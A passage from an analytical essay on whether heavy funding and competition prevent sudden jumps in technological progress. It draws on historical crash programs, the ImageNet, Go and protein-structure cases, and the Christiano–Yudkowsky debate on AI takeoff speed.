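This is what we would expect if money has more effect in neglected fields. But the officials picked subjects that looked both urgent and promising, and antibiotics would surely have attracted researchers after 1945 without their support. Comparing growth before and after the war accounts for differences between subjects that already existed, but not for an opportunity that appeared at the same time as the money. Gross and Sampat do not attribute all of the postwar growth to the program.

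The effects extended beyond medicine. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on all the inventions that the research office had funded and found that the office's spending helped create clusters of technology companies around the country. Those places had more high-tech startups and jobs, an effect that lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventors and companies benefit from being near one another, so an early advantage keeps growing. Concentrated spending can therefore leave a field with more competitors than it had before.

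Both studies measure how much research and business activity followed, not the size of individual advances. They therefore provide good evidence for a change of slope but little evidence about jumps.

### The war on cancer

In 1971, President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began the "war on cancer." The budget of the National Cancer Institute roughly tripled over the next five years, but the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, but much of the fall came from people smoking less.

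The program produced nothing like the rapid victory that some of its supporters had hoped for, but whether it failed depends on the measure and the time allowed. Doctors made large gains against some cancers, including childhood leukemia, and research from the 1970s contributed to later drugs. Death rates also respond slowly, because many patients who die in a given year developed the disease long before.

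James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in the wartime research office, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. The office concentrated on applying existing knowledge, and there was enough of it for radar and penicillin. In 1971, by contrast, biologists did not yet know how damaged genes make a cell cancerous, and cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes. More money could pay for more experiments, but nobody knew enough to plan the production of a cure.

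### What the money bought

| Program | Rivals | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | Two rich states | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Jump of 80 to 500 years, depending on the trend |
| V-2 | No close rival | Altitude | Jump of 120 years, but not a robust one |
| Hydrogen bomb | Two states, three years apart | Explosive power per kilogram | Little above the steep trend since 1945 |
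| Apollo | Two states | Distance of people from Earth | Earlier date, no clear jump |
| Microwave radar | Several states at war | Working equipment | Earlier date |
| Natural penicillin | About 20 firms | Monthly output | Enormous growth and an earlier date |
| Natural penicillin | About 20 firms | Syphilis deaths | No jump |
| Synthetic penicillin | A dozen organizations | A usable synthesis | No visible effect during the war |
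| Wartime medical research | One main funder, many laboratories | Publications and new drugs | Change of slope |
| War on cancer | One main funder, many laboratories | Death rate | No visible effect for about 20 years |

The entries for earlier arrival are the least certain, because they depend on what would have happened without the program. For the missile and the hydrogen bomb, the gap between the first and second countries' tests suggests a gain of roughly one to three years. That probably understates the effect of the spending, since each country was hurrying because of the other.

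All of these programs received a surge of money, so the surge alone cannot explain why their results differed. The number of rivals does not explain the differences well either, because the clearest jump came in a race between two rich states, and two other races between the same states produced no clear jump.

The technology and knowledge each program started with explain more. The missile brought a sudden jump in speed because nothing could cross the Atlantic at a speed between an airplane's and a ballistic missile's, at least with the technology of the time. The hydrogen bomb and penicillin had to beat predecessors that were already good and had recently improved a great deal. Researchers working on synthetic penicillin and cancer lacked knowledge that money could not buy quickly. Where the main problem was engineering or production, as with radar and natural penicillin, funding brought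 quick results, but mostly by bringing forward something that people already knew how to make on a small scale.

These programs are famous, and people tend to remember the ones that succeeded spectacularly or disappointed the public. The research office's 2,500 contracts would be a fairer sample because they include obscure projects and failures as well as radar and penicillin. To use them as a test, someone would have to find data on each technology's performance over time and measure its largest jump, as AI Impacts did for altitude and explosives.

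## Jumps in contested machine-learning fields

In machine learning, many teams often compete openly to raise the same score. These contests test whether competition makes progress smooth more directly than crash programs do, because crash programs usually have few rivals. Critics of the argument from competition often cite three cases: image recognition in 2012, the board game Go from 2015 to 2017, and protein structure prediction in 2018 and 2020.

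AI Impacts would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. A spectacular result alone is therefore not enough to count against the argument. For each case, we need to know how large the jump was and how much effort had already gone into improving the measure.

### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. An annual contest using ImageNet began the next year. According to teaching slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), programs learned from 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-five error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

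The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, and the best of 2011 had about 25.8 percent. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with 15.3 percent, using a program now called AlexNet. The runner-up had 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

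The winners of 2010 and 2011 had used support vector machines, a statistical method for drawing boundaries between categories. These relied on hand-designed features, such as the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the whole picture in several layers and learns useful filters from the examples. The Toronto team trained it for about a week on two video-game graphics processors that cost roughly $500 each.

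AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump from 16.4 percent, the error AlexNet achieved without extra training photographs. If errors normally fall by a constant percentage, the yearly rate before AlexNet was

ln(28.2 / 25.8) = 0.089,

and AlexNet's improvement was worth

ln(25.8 / 16.4) / 0.089 = about 5 years.

Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a jump of 4 years. Other assumptions about the shape of the trend give 3 or 6 years, and using the winning figure of 15.3 percent gives a range of 3 to 7 years.

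A trend based on two contests is very weak evidence. AlexNet's rivals made no progress in 2012, and including that year in the trend halves the earlier rate, which makes the jump equal to about ten years of progress at that rate. Grace lists AlexNet among the cases without a robust jump. The only other AI trend in that survey, computer chess, had no substantial jump either, but Grace considers two trends too few to show whether AI is typical.

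Neural networks were a known but neglected approach to this problem. Researchers had used a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in the 1990s, and a Swiss group had won a traffic-sign recognition contest with one in 2011, but most vision researchers still preferred hand-designed features. AlexNet therefore came from a neglected approach inside a contested field, so whether it counts as a jump in a contested area again depends on where the boundary is drawn.

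The field was not very contested either. Only 21 teams entered the first three contests combined, and most were small research groups. The opportunity was also new, rather than one researchers had overlooked for decades. Large neural networks need many examples and a lot of computing, and no public collection like ImageNet existed before 2009.

Competition and investment grew quickly after 2012. In 2013, 24 teams entered, most using convolutional networks, and Google bought the company that the Toronto researchers had founded. The table lists the best results achieved without extra training photographs.

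| Year | Winner's home | Top-five error | Reduction from the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a startup | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | 47% |

Google and Microsoft each cut errors by a larger percentage than AlexNet had, but neither result was a full year ahead of the trend since 2012, because everyone was improving so fast. AlexNet looks more like the start of faster progress than an isolated jump.

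The winner's lead also shrank, from 2012, when the runner-up made 71 percent more mistakes, to 2014, when it made only 9 percent more. The argument from competition predicts smaller leads, but the improvements from one winner to the next did not become small. By 2015 the best programs made fewer mistakes than the better of two people who had tried the test, who got 5.1 percent wrong. The contest ended in 2017, when there was little room left to improve on this measure.

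### Go, 2015 to 2017

People have written Go programs since 1968, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The best programs before AlphaGo judged a position largely by playing many partly random games from it to the end. DeepMind, a company owned by Google, added two kinds of neural network in AlphaGo. One suggests promising moves and the other estimates who is winning, as *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes.

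In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016, it won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016). It beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes it as starting with only the rules.

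To measure the jump we need a rating. Under the Elo system, which chess players also use, a player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A lead of 230 points gives 79 percent. Go players also measure strength in stones, the number of extra moves that a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Christiano, in the conversation published by Christiano and colleagues, follows DeepMind in treating 230 points as about one stone.

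Christiano estimates that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, which roughly fits that trend. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and expected programs to surpass people in about four years, which was a year too early.

AlphaGo was nevertheless far ahead of its rivals. Running on one computer, it won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of

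400 × log₁₀(0.998 / 0.002) = about 1,080 points,

or five years at Christiano's estimate of 200 points a year. Some of the opponents were weak, so the lead over the very best was probably smaller. The large lead is compatible with the long trend because progress had slowed in the years before 2015. Someone who extended the slow years would have seen a jump, while someone who extended the longer trend would have seen almost none.

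The larger departure from the trend came in 2017. Christiano puts the best version about 3,200 points above the program of 2012, which gives

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule.

At least two of those years came from using more computing power during games, and testing a program against earlier versions of itself tends to exaggerate its gains. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind was five years ahead but settled on about ten after this calculation, which would be a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale.

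*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, shows that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. But this extra hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's strength, because the full system beat the single-computer version only 77 percent of the time, a difference of about 210 rating points, or one stone.

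In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump mainly to the lack of earlier effort. He says that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from an individual programmer. One person had written most of Zen, a leading earlier program, while the first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. Facebook also began working on Go around this time, and its program climbed two or three amateur ranks within months. Two rich companies therefore made fast progress after entering a field with little funding, which supports Christiano's reading.

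The explanation is hard to test because nobody knew in advance how much faster a larger team would be. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, 20 people would achieve in three years what one person achieves in 60 years. If it were proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, they would achieve what one person does in about 13 years. The 16 years' worth of progress between 2012 and 2017 falls within this range, but so would a jump several times as large.

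Yudkowsky instead concludes that a small change in technology can produce a large change in ability, because AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with little that was new to AI as a whole. Both interpretations may be right. Convolutional networks had improved for three years in image recognition, a better-funded field, and Go programmers had barely begun to use them. A poorly funded field can jump when someone adopts methods that another field has paid to develop.

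A critic on Astral Codex Ten objected that outsiders saw AlphaGo's progress as separate, startling results, even if it might look continuous on a graph of DeepMind's internal versions from 2014 to 2018. Even if extra spending explains the jump, rivals may have had little warning.

Others caught up after DeepMind published its methods. Facebook released a program in 2018 that beat top professionals, and volunteers built another, Leela Zero, by pooling their home computers. In 2019, the programmer David Wu released KataGo, which needed about one-fiftieth as much computing to train as comparable programs. This much smaller project found a large gain in efficiency that DeepMind had not. But Go never became a lasting industry, so it cannot show how technology progresses when several rich companies compete for years.

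### Protein structure, 2018 and 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994, they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes are not yet public and give entrants only the amino-acid sequences (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

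The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the size of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 60 percent of a protein's residues are predicted to within 1 ångström of their true positions, 80 percent to within 2, 95 percent to within 4 and all to within 8, the Global Distance Test score is about 84. A random prediction scores about 20. A score of 70 usually means the overall shape is accurate, and a score above 90 means the fine details are right too.

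In the CASP protein-structure prediction contest, the best scores on the hardest proteins barely moved for about ten years before 2012. Researchers then learned to use evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids tend to change together across related proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also entered the contest, describes this history in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). DeepMind first entered in 2018 with AlphaFold, which predicted a range of likely distances between amino acids rather than just whether they touched.

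AlQuraishi calculates that AlphaFold's improvement on the 2016 result was about 1.8 times the recent average per contest. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, a jump of 1.6 years. The second-placed group was almost exactly on trend. AlQuraishi warns against trusting a trend based on so few contests. The jump would be far larger if measured against the flat decade before those contests.

Rival groups already had much of what they needed. Jinbo Xu's group had independently begun to predict distances, and Yang Zhang's had a better method for turning predictions into shapes, but neither group had combined the two. AlQuraishi thinks that without AlphaFold, combining them might have produced a similar gain by the 2020 contest. DeepMind explained enough of its method in 2018 for others to reproduce it, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that other groups had outperformed the first AlphaFold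 by 2020.

By then DeepMind had built a different system, AlphaFold 2, which worked directly from related protein sequences and produced the three-dimensional shape in a single network whose parts DeepMind could train together. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's median score as 92.4. On moderately difficult proteins, it scored around 90 while the best other teams scored about 75, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. For about two-thirds of the proteins, its predicted backbone was as accurate as one determined by experiment.

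The size of this jump depends on the baseline. In 2018, AlQuraishi estimated that if progress continued at AlphaFold's pace, the average score on the hardest proteins might reach about 85 in four years. The organizers' trend line for difficult proteins reached that level in two years, a jump of two years. However, AlQuraishi also expected scores above 90 on most proteins to take another ten years. By that forecast, AlphaFold 2 was eight years early. The ten-year figure is a forecast, not a measured trend, but it may better account for the difficulty of getting the last details right.

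A moderate gain in the score also made a large difference to users. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky notes that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein shapes, while the first AlphaFold was not. For biologists who needed accurate details, the tool became useful almost at once, even though anyone watching the scores would have seen a warning in 2018.

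CASP had many competitors, with 97 groups from 19 countries taking part across its categories in 2020. Most of the groups working on protein shapes were academic, although Microsoft and Tencent also entered. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Hasnain quotes AlQuraishi's 2018 estimate that the academic field had dozens of groups and probably a few hundred researchers at most. If the field had 200 people at $150,000 each, it spent about $30 million a year. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, though most of that went to other projects.

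DeepMind's computing budget was large by academic standards, but AlQuraishi puts more weight on how it organized the work. Experienced researchers worked full time toward one goal, and 18 of them shared first authorship. University groups depend on students who soon leave, and their members need individual credit. AlQuraishi suggests that if the same research had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published the ideas along the way. The final accuracy might have been the same, but progress would have come in smaller steps.

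Many groups had also wrongly assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require simulating the forces between atoms, so their searches were not fully independent. CASP's organizers shared this assumption, which is why they introduced a separate category for refining models in 2008. AlphaFold 2 did better without a separate simulation stage.

The drug industry had far more money and an obvious interest in proteins, but had invested little in this problem. Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 “What just happened?”* (2018) quotes AlQuraishi calling it an indictment of the large drug companies that an outsider beat them. Their low investment seems to contradict the premise that large rewards attract investors, but the companies may have judged their financial interest correctly. AlQuraishi later wrote that better predictions would probably not change drug discovery much in the short term, because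 most of the cost comes at later stages.

Christiano similarly guessed in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had little monetary value, though he said he knew little about its uses. That guess looks much too low as a judgment of its scientific value, since the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the argument from competition depends more on monetary value than on prestige.

Rivals again caught up quickly once they knew what was possible. In July 2021, seven months after AlphaFold 2's result, a University of Washington group published a free system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and DeepMind released its own code. By the next contest, in 2022, researchers were building on AlphaFold, as CIISB's *After AlphaFold* recounts. Predictions of how several proteins fit together had improved little in 2020 but became much better in 2022, with many groups advancing together because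 they shared the same breakthrough.

Companies and well-funded startups then joined the field. In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA and drug molecules, but they did not release the code at first. Two rival systems reached similar accuracy within about six months. In 2025, one of the rival teams released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. The leader's advantage now lasted months, but new systems kept adding substantial abilities.

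### Many rivals, small budgets

| Case | Rivals before the jump | Earlier effort | Change in the best result | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 | About 7 teams a year | Small research groups | Error from 25.8% to 15.3% | 3 to 7 years, or about 10 if the flat year counts |
| Go, 2015–2017 | Many programs | Mostly individuals and small teams | About 3,200 points in five years | About 10 years |
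| Proteins, 2018 | Dozens of groups | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year | 1.8 times the usual gain | About 1.6 years |
| Proteins, 2020 | 97 groups in all categories | Similar, plus DeepMind since before 2018 | From just over 60 to about 85 on the hardest proteins | 2 to 8 years |

These cases are evidence against the idea that having many rivals protects a field from jumps. Protein prediction had by far the most groups, yet one entrant twice outperformed all the others by a wide margin. None of the jumps was close to a century of progress, but in a fast field a few years of progress can be a very large improvement.

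These jumps do not count in the same way against total spending as a predictor. All three fields had little funding when they jumped, compared with what a large company could spend, so supporters of the argument can reasonably say that easy gains remained.

For Go and proteins, the size of the largest team seems to predict jumps better than the number of teams or their combined budget. If 200 people were already working on protein prediction, the 18 lead researchers behind AlphaFold 2 increased the total by only 9 percent. The more important change was that one group could pursue a single plan at a scale no other group could match. Team size does not explain AlexNet, whose three creators had modest equipment and won with an approach that most rivals had dismissed.

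Like the famous crash programs, these cases are a selective sample. AI Impacts notes that even a real jump by AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for several board games, would mean little if it were the only jump among many areas of recent progress. A fair count would include the many other machine-learning contests in which the winner was only slightly better than the previous year's winner.

The ImageNet competition after 2012 is the closest thing to a test case for a field with several rich competitors. Over the next three years, no winner was far ahead of the new trend, but two of them each nearly halved the error in a single year.

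## The dispute over whether competition among AI developers rules out a jump

Nobody had spent much money on image recognition, Go or protein prediction when they jumped. In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that powerful AI will come from a field with far more investment. He thought the world was then spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars before AI transforms the world. A developer could then leap ahead only by finding an improvement that the whole industry had missed. Yudkowsky agreed that AI might develop this way but saw no reason to assume it, because the money might go to the wrong approach.

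### Why heavy spending might prevent a jump

Christiano expects investors to fund a technology well before it reaches its full power. He argues that if someone can raise $1 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising $500 million to train one that could only transform it, because even six months of profits would be enormous. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success.

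Yudkowsky replied that valuable things do take work, but that the argument also assumes powerful AI will cost something like $100 billion, several companies will have spent $10 billion each beforehand, and $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. He thinks an important advance sometimes takes only 20 or 200 people, and that core research often does not scale well past about 50 people.

If he is right about the 50, a company with 5,000 researchers can't make a central discovery a hundred times as fast, but it can run a hundred teams. Those teams make a surprise from outside less likely only if they try different things. Even with the right idea, a small group may be unable to afford the computers to test it at full size.

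Yudkowsky suggested that adding a single missing piece can turn a failing system into a working one. His example was an AI that does not work until somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a neural network. Christiano answered that this happens all the time in individual projects but not to the best systems in the world, whose builders have already made the easy improvements.

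That answer works well for techniques the leaders already know, but less well for new inventions. Christiano doubted that the Transformer had made graphs of AI progress jump much, though he had only one graph in mind. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the Transformer made training about 77 times as efficient at 2017 budgets. If their extrapolation from small models holds, this suggests a bigger jump than he supposed.

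### Secrets

Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for an important fact that people could find out but hardly anyone knows. He describes Christiano as holding that AI can have no secret so large that somebody spends $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks major advances often come from work close to, but outside, the areas that get most of the money.

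Startups provide a rough test, since their founders often believe that large companies have missed something. Yudkowsky pointed out that no earlier company had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. A commenter on a later summary of the debate replied that the test should include all startups, not just the winners. If startups as a group earned 100 percent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, investors would be overlooking enormous opportunities, but a return of 10 percent after counting the failures would look like an ordinary reward for risk.

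Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added that Thiel has been a superb investor, yet none of his startups in physical technology seemed to have come close to its grandest vision. This suggests that most people who think they have a world-changing secret are wrong. It is weaker evidence on whether such secrets exist, because a group of investments with one real secret in ten thousand would look much the same.

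A leader can lack close rivals even in a crowded field. Yudkowsky had heard that Steve Jobs searched for a successor nearly as good as himself and found nobody. Shulman replied that this is statistically expected for people who are exceptional in several ways at once. For example, only one person in ten billion would be in the top 1 percent on each of five independent traits. An AI system that needs several rare ingredients might also have no close rivals for a while, although companies can copy techniques more easily than people can copy talents. Shulman expects the leaders in a technology to be months to a few years ahead, based on data about markets and inventions.

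Christiano expected competitors to erode the large markup that Nvidia charged for its AI chips. Google and others did build rival chips, but Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65 percent in its 2022 financial year to about 75 percent in its 2025 financial year. Large profits attracted rivals, as Christiano's argument requires, but the rivals did not quickly catch up. This shows that a lead can last despite competition, but it is not evidence of a jump, since Nvidia can keep its lead while improving its chips gradually.

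### What an efficient market cannot know

Bensinger argued that even investors in a perfectly efficient market can be surprised by facts that nobody has discovered. Investors in 1935 could all have been rational and well informed without putting any money into a fission bomb. Similarly, share prices in an efficient market already reflect what people know. This makes large movements hard to predict but doesn't prevent them, since news can still halve a price in a day.

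An invented example shows what competition can and cannot exclude. Suppose that ten laboratories could each make some large improvement cheaply, and that each has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing it within a year. The chance that all ten miss it is

0.5¹⁰ = 0.1 percent.

If the idea is so strange that each laboratory has only a 1 percent chance of noticing it, they all miss it with probability

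0.99¹⁰ = 90 percent.

With a hundred laboratories, the figure is still 37 percent. Competition therefore quickly uses up improvements that look promising to informed people, but it can leave others untried for years.

Shah defended the use of history even where nobody can explain the pattern. If new facts very rarely have an immediate large effect in a great many fields, Shah thinks it is reasonable to infer that some unknown common cause makes facts with such effects rare, and to expect that cause to apply to AI too. One could instead conclude that the fields are unrelated and that the pattern is therefore not evidence about AI.

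Shah compared AI to a stranger called Alice. Most people do not keep a fake skeleton at home, so we should give less than a 10 percent chance that Alice does, even though the answer depends entirely on Alice. If we learned that she ran a haunted house every Halloween, we should raise the estimate a lot. For AI, Shah started from about a 5 percent chance of a jump and knew of no detail that should move him far from it.

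Bensinger answered that someone standing in a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. He argued that human intelligence has already taken over the world once, so the general rate of jumps in technologies such as bridges and steam engines is weak evidence about a machine with the same kind of intelligence. He could understand someone giving a 25 percent probability to a future like the one Yudkowsky expects, but not how the AI industry's efficiency alone could lower that to 5 percent. Karnofsky, by contrast, did not see how he could give this claim more than 5 percent without giving as much to countless startups with plausible plans to revolutionize their industries.

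Bensinger's comparison is more useful for understanding the effects of AI than the path to it. We cannot infer from the human example whether useful intermediate steps exist, and the history of other technologies is still relevant to that narrower question.

### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change can have a vast effect comes from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much in common, and he argues that natural selection can have added only a limited number of genes since the two lines separated. Selection favored abilities such as making handaxes and outwitting other people, but the resulting brain could also build nuclear power stations and send people to the Moon. Chimpanzees do not get a tenth of the way there. He concludes that for some possible designs of a mind, a modest addition brings a huge range of new abilities.

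Christiano has called the leap in ability from apes to humans the best argument for a fast takeoff, but he thinks it is weak because evolution did not select for the ability to do science. Progress can be smooth on the measure that somebody is trying to improve and abrupt on others. AI Impacts similarly found more jumps in the incidental features of products than in their main performance. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily than it did between apes and humans.

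Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might develop differently, but not evidence that it will. He argued that widely capable designs are possible regardless of what evolution selected for, and that a developer may find one before weaker systems much affect the economy.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether other species lack the beginnings of culture because evolution overlooked something useful, or because culture is of little use to an animal that is not already close to human in other ways. The answer could help settle the dispute. If evolution overlooked something useful, developers who reward usefulness should find the equivalent in AI early and improve it gradually. If the equivalent is nearly useless until late in AI development, no company can profit from the intermediate stages, and competition will not lead companies to develop them. Another participant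 expects a continuous takeoff even if developers search as blindly as evolution did, provided that they keep judging AI by how useful it is.

People were also around for a very long time before they built spaceships. On the gradual account, human brains crossed a threshold that let knowledge accumulate across generations, which eventually made spaceships possible. Christiano guesses that this accumulation overtook biological evolution when both were about equally fast, on a scale of a few hundred thousand years. AI would not have to repeat that wait, because developers can train it on what people have written down. But existing models already have this advantage, so it does not by itself imply a future jump.

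### AI that speeds up AI research

Competition can use up the improvements available to human researchers, but AI that does research may keep finding new ones faster. Tom Davidson modelled this process in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Suppose that AI automates a share x of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies total output by at least

1 / (1 − x).

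Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, until the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. Davidson's best guess for this limit is

1 / (1 − x)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Lowest increase in output | Highest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

These figures describe the immediate effect, before further discoveries become harder to make. Output rises continuously as automation spreads, but most of the increase comes when automation is nearly complete.

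Davidson compares AI that could readily automate 20 percent of mental work, weighted by its economic value, with AI that could automate all of it. He guesses that training the stronger AI would take about 10,000 times as much computing, after adjusting for better algorithms. If investment grew but AI did not help, developers would get from the weaker AI to the stronger one in about eight years. When he includes AI's contribution and varies the assumptions, the median is about three years. He expects the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals to AI that far surpasses them, to take less than a year.

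The model assumes that AI improves continuously as research effort grows, so none of this speed comes from a jump. Competition does not slow progress either, because rising investment is part of what makes it fast. Fast progress can also turn a small lead into a large one. If one company is three months ahead when research becomes ten times as fast, its lead soon equals 30 months of progress at the old rate, unless its rivals can buy or copy the same AI researchers.

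Yudkowsky doubts that companies will use the weaker systems widely enough to produce this gradual acceleration. Earlier versions may not be useful for research, or large firms may be slow to adopt them. Christiano conceded part of the point: he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to let AI speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds. Competition makes such a refusal somewhat less likely, because a company that holds back expects a rival to go ahead.

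### How likely a jump is

A commenter on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* disputed Shah's starting figure of 5 percent, objecting that a sample of 50 technologies had given a much higher rate of big discontinuities. This appears to be Sempere's sample, where the rate is about 10 percent even under AI Impacts' stricter test. AI Impacts also considers the default chance of a particular large jump quite low, and it finds the arguments that AGI is an exception to be uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

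Davidson considered a stronger version of the chimpanzee argument, in which evolution had been selecting for the very measure that jumped. He thought even that would be only two or three times as likely in a world where a new technique could make AI improve vastly faster within months than in a world where none could. A factor of three raises a starting probability of 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) to 14 percent (odds of 3 to 19), and a starting probability of 10 percent to 25 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since the starting rates cover different kinds of events, but people who agree about chimpanzees can still disagree about AI because they start from different rates.

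Davidson's own estimate is lower. In the report for Open Philanthropy, he tentatively judges that there is about a 6 percent chance that AI will make more than ten years of progress at once somewhere around the human level. He also uses his judgment to add about 10 percentage points to his model's probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mainly to account for the possibility of such a jump.

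### A fast takeoff without a jump

Christiano gives about a 30 percent chance that world output will double within one year before it has doubled over any four-year period. He gives perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of future that Yudkowsky imagines. Neither figure is an estimate of how often competitive fields jump.

Two hypothetical growth paths show how the four-year test works. If annual growth doubles each year, from 4 percent to 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 128 percent, output grows by a factor of 2.7 in the four years before the final year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead rises from 4 percent to 20 and then 100 percent, output grows by only 35 percent in the four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as fast, even though the growth rate rose by the same factor each year, which doesn't require a jump in any technology.

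Christiano meant the threshold to exceed anything in history, but accepted a correction when someone pointed out that AI Impacts had found two possible precedents around the agricultural revolution. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, each of the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the one before. No doubling since has been even twice as fast as the one before it. Davidson nevertheless thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that AI will at some point make output double more than eight times as fast as it did the time before. That is at least three times the probability he gives to a large technological jump, so by his estimates such an abrupt economic change would more likely come from rapid but continuous progress than from a jump.

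*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) makes a related distinction between the "sudden emergence" of AGI and an "explosive aftermath". The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it. People often discuss the two together, but either could happen without the other, and Garfinkel considers sudden emergence less likely. Competition between human developers is mainly an argument against sudden emergence. It is much less relevant to the aftermath, when AI may do most of the research.

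Yudkowsky thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He argues that a vaccine can be designed in a day but take much longer to approve, and that laws that prevent people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. He expects output to stay roughly on trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore such limits. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and data centers leave plenty of room for growth, and that every country is unlikely to forbid that growth. If Yudkowsky is right, the four-year test could show a sudden takeoff even if AI had improved steadily for years.

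### The same dispute in 2026

People were still disagreeing about the test in an online discussion eight years after Christiano proposed it. One participant argued that takeoff had not begun, because AI had not discernibly affected world output. If transformative AI still arrived within a few years, the participant said, that would be what Christiano calls a fast takeoff. Another thought takeoff had begun, but under conditions the old models did not anticipate. This participant said AI had become better than most people at some things but was still weak at others, and was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

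Both can be right, because one describes the economy and the other describes what AI can do. But a slow takeoff is harder to achieve if powerful AI is close. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2031, a slow takeoff requires growth to average about 19 percent a year from the start of 2027.

In Davidson's simulations, takeoff is also faster when AGI arrives earlier. When he lowers his median estimate of the computing needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the median takeoff shortens from 2.9 years to 1.7, again without a jump.

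## How contested and how smooth frontier AI is in 2026

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them, has several very rich competitors, which image recognition, Go and protein prediction lacked when they improved suddenly. If competition makes progress smoother, frontier AI should be improving smoothly.

### Rivals

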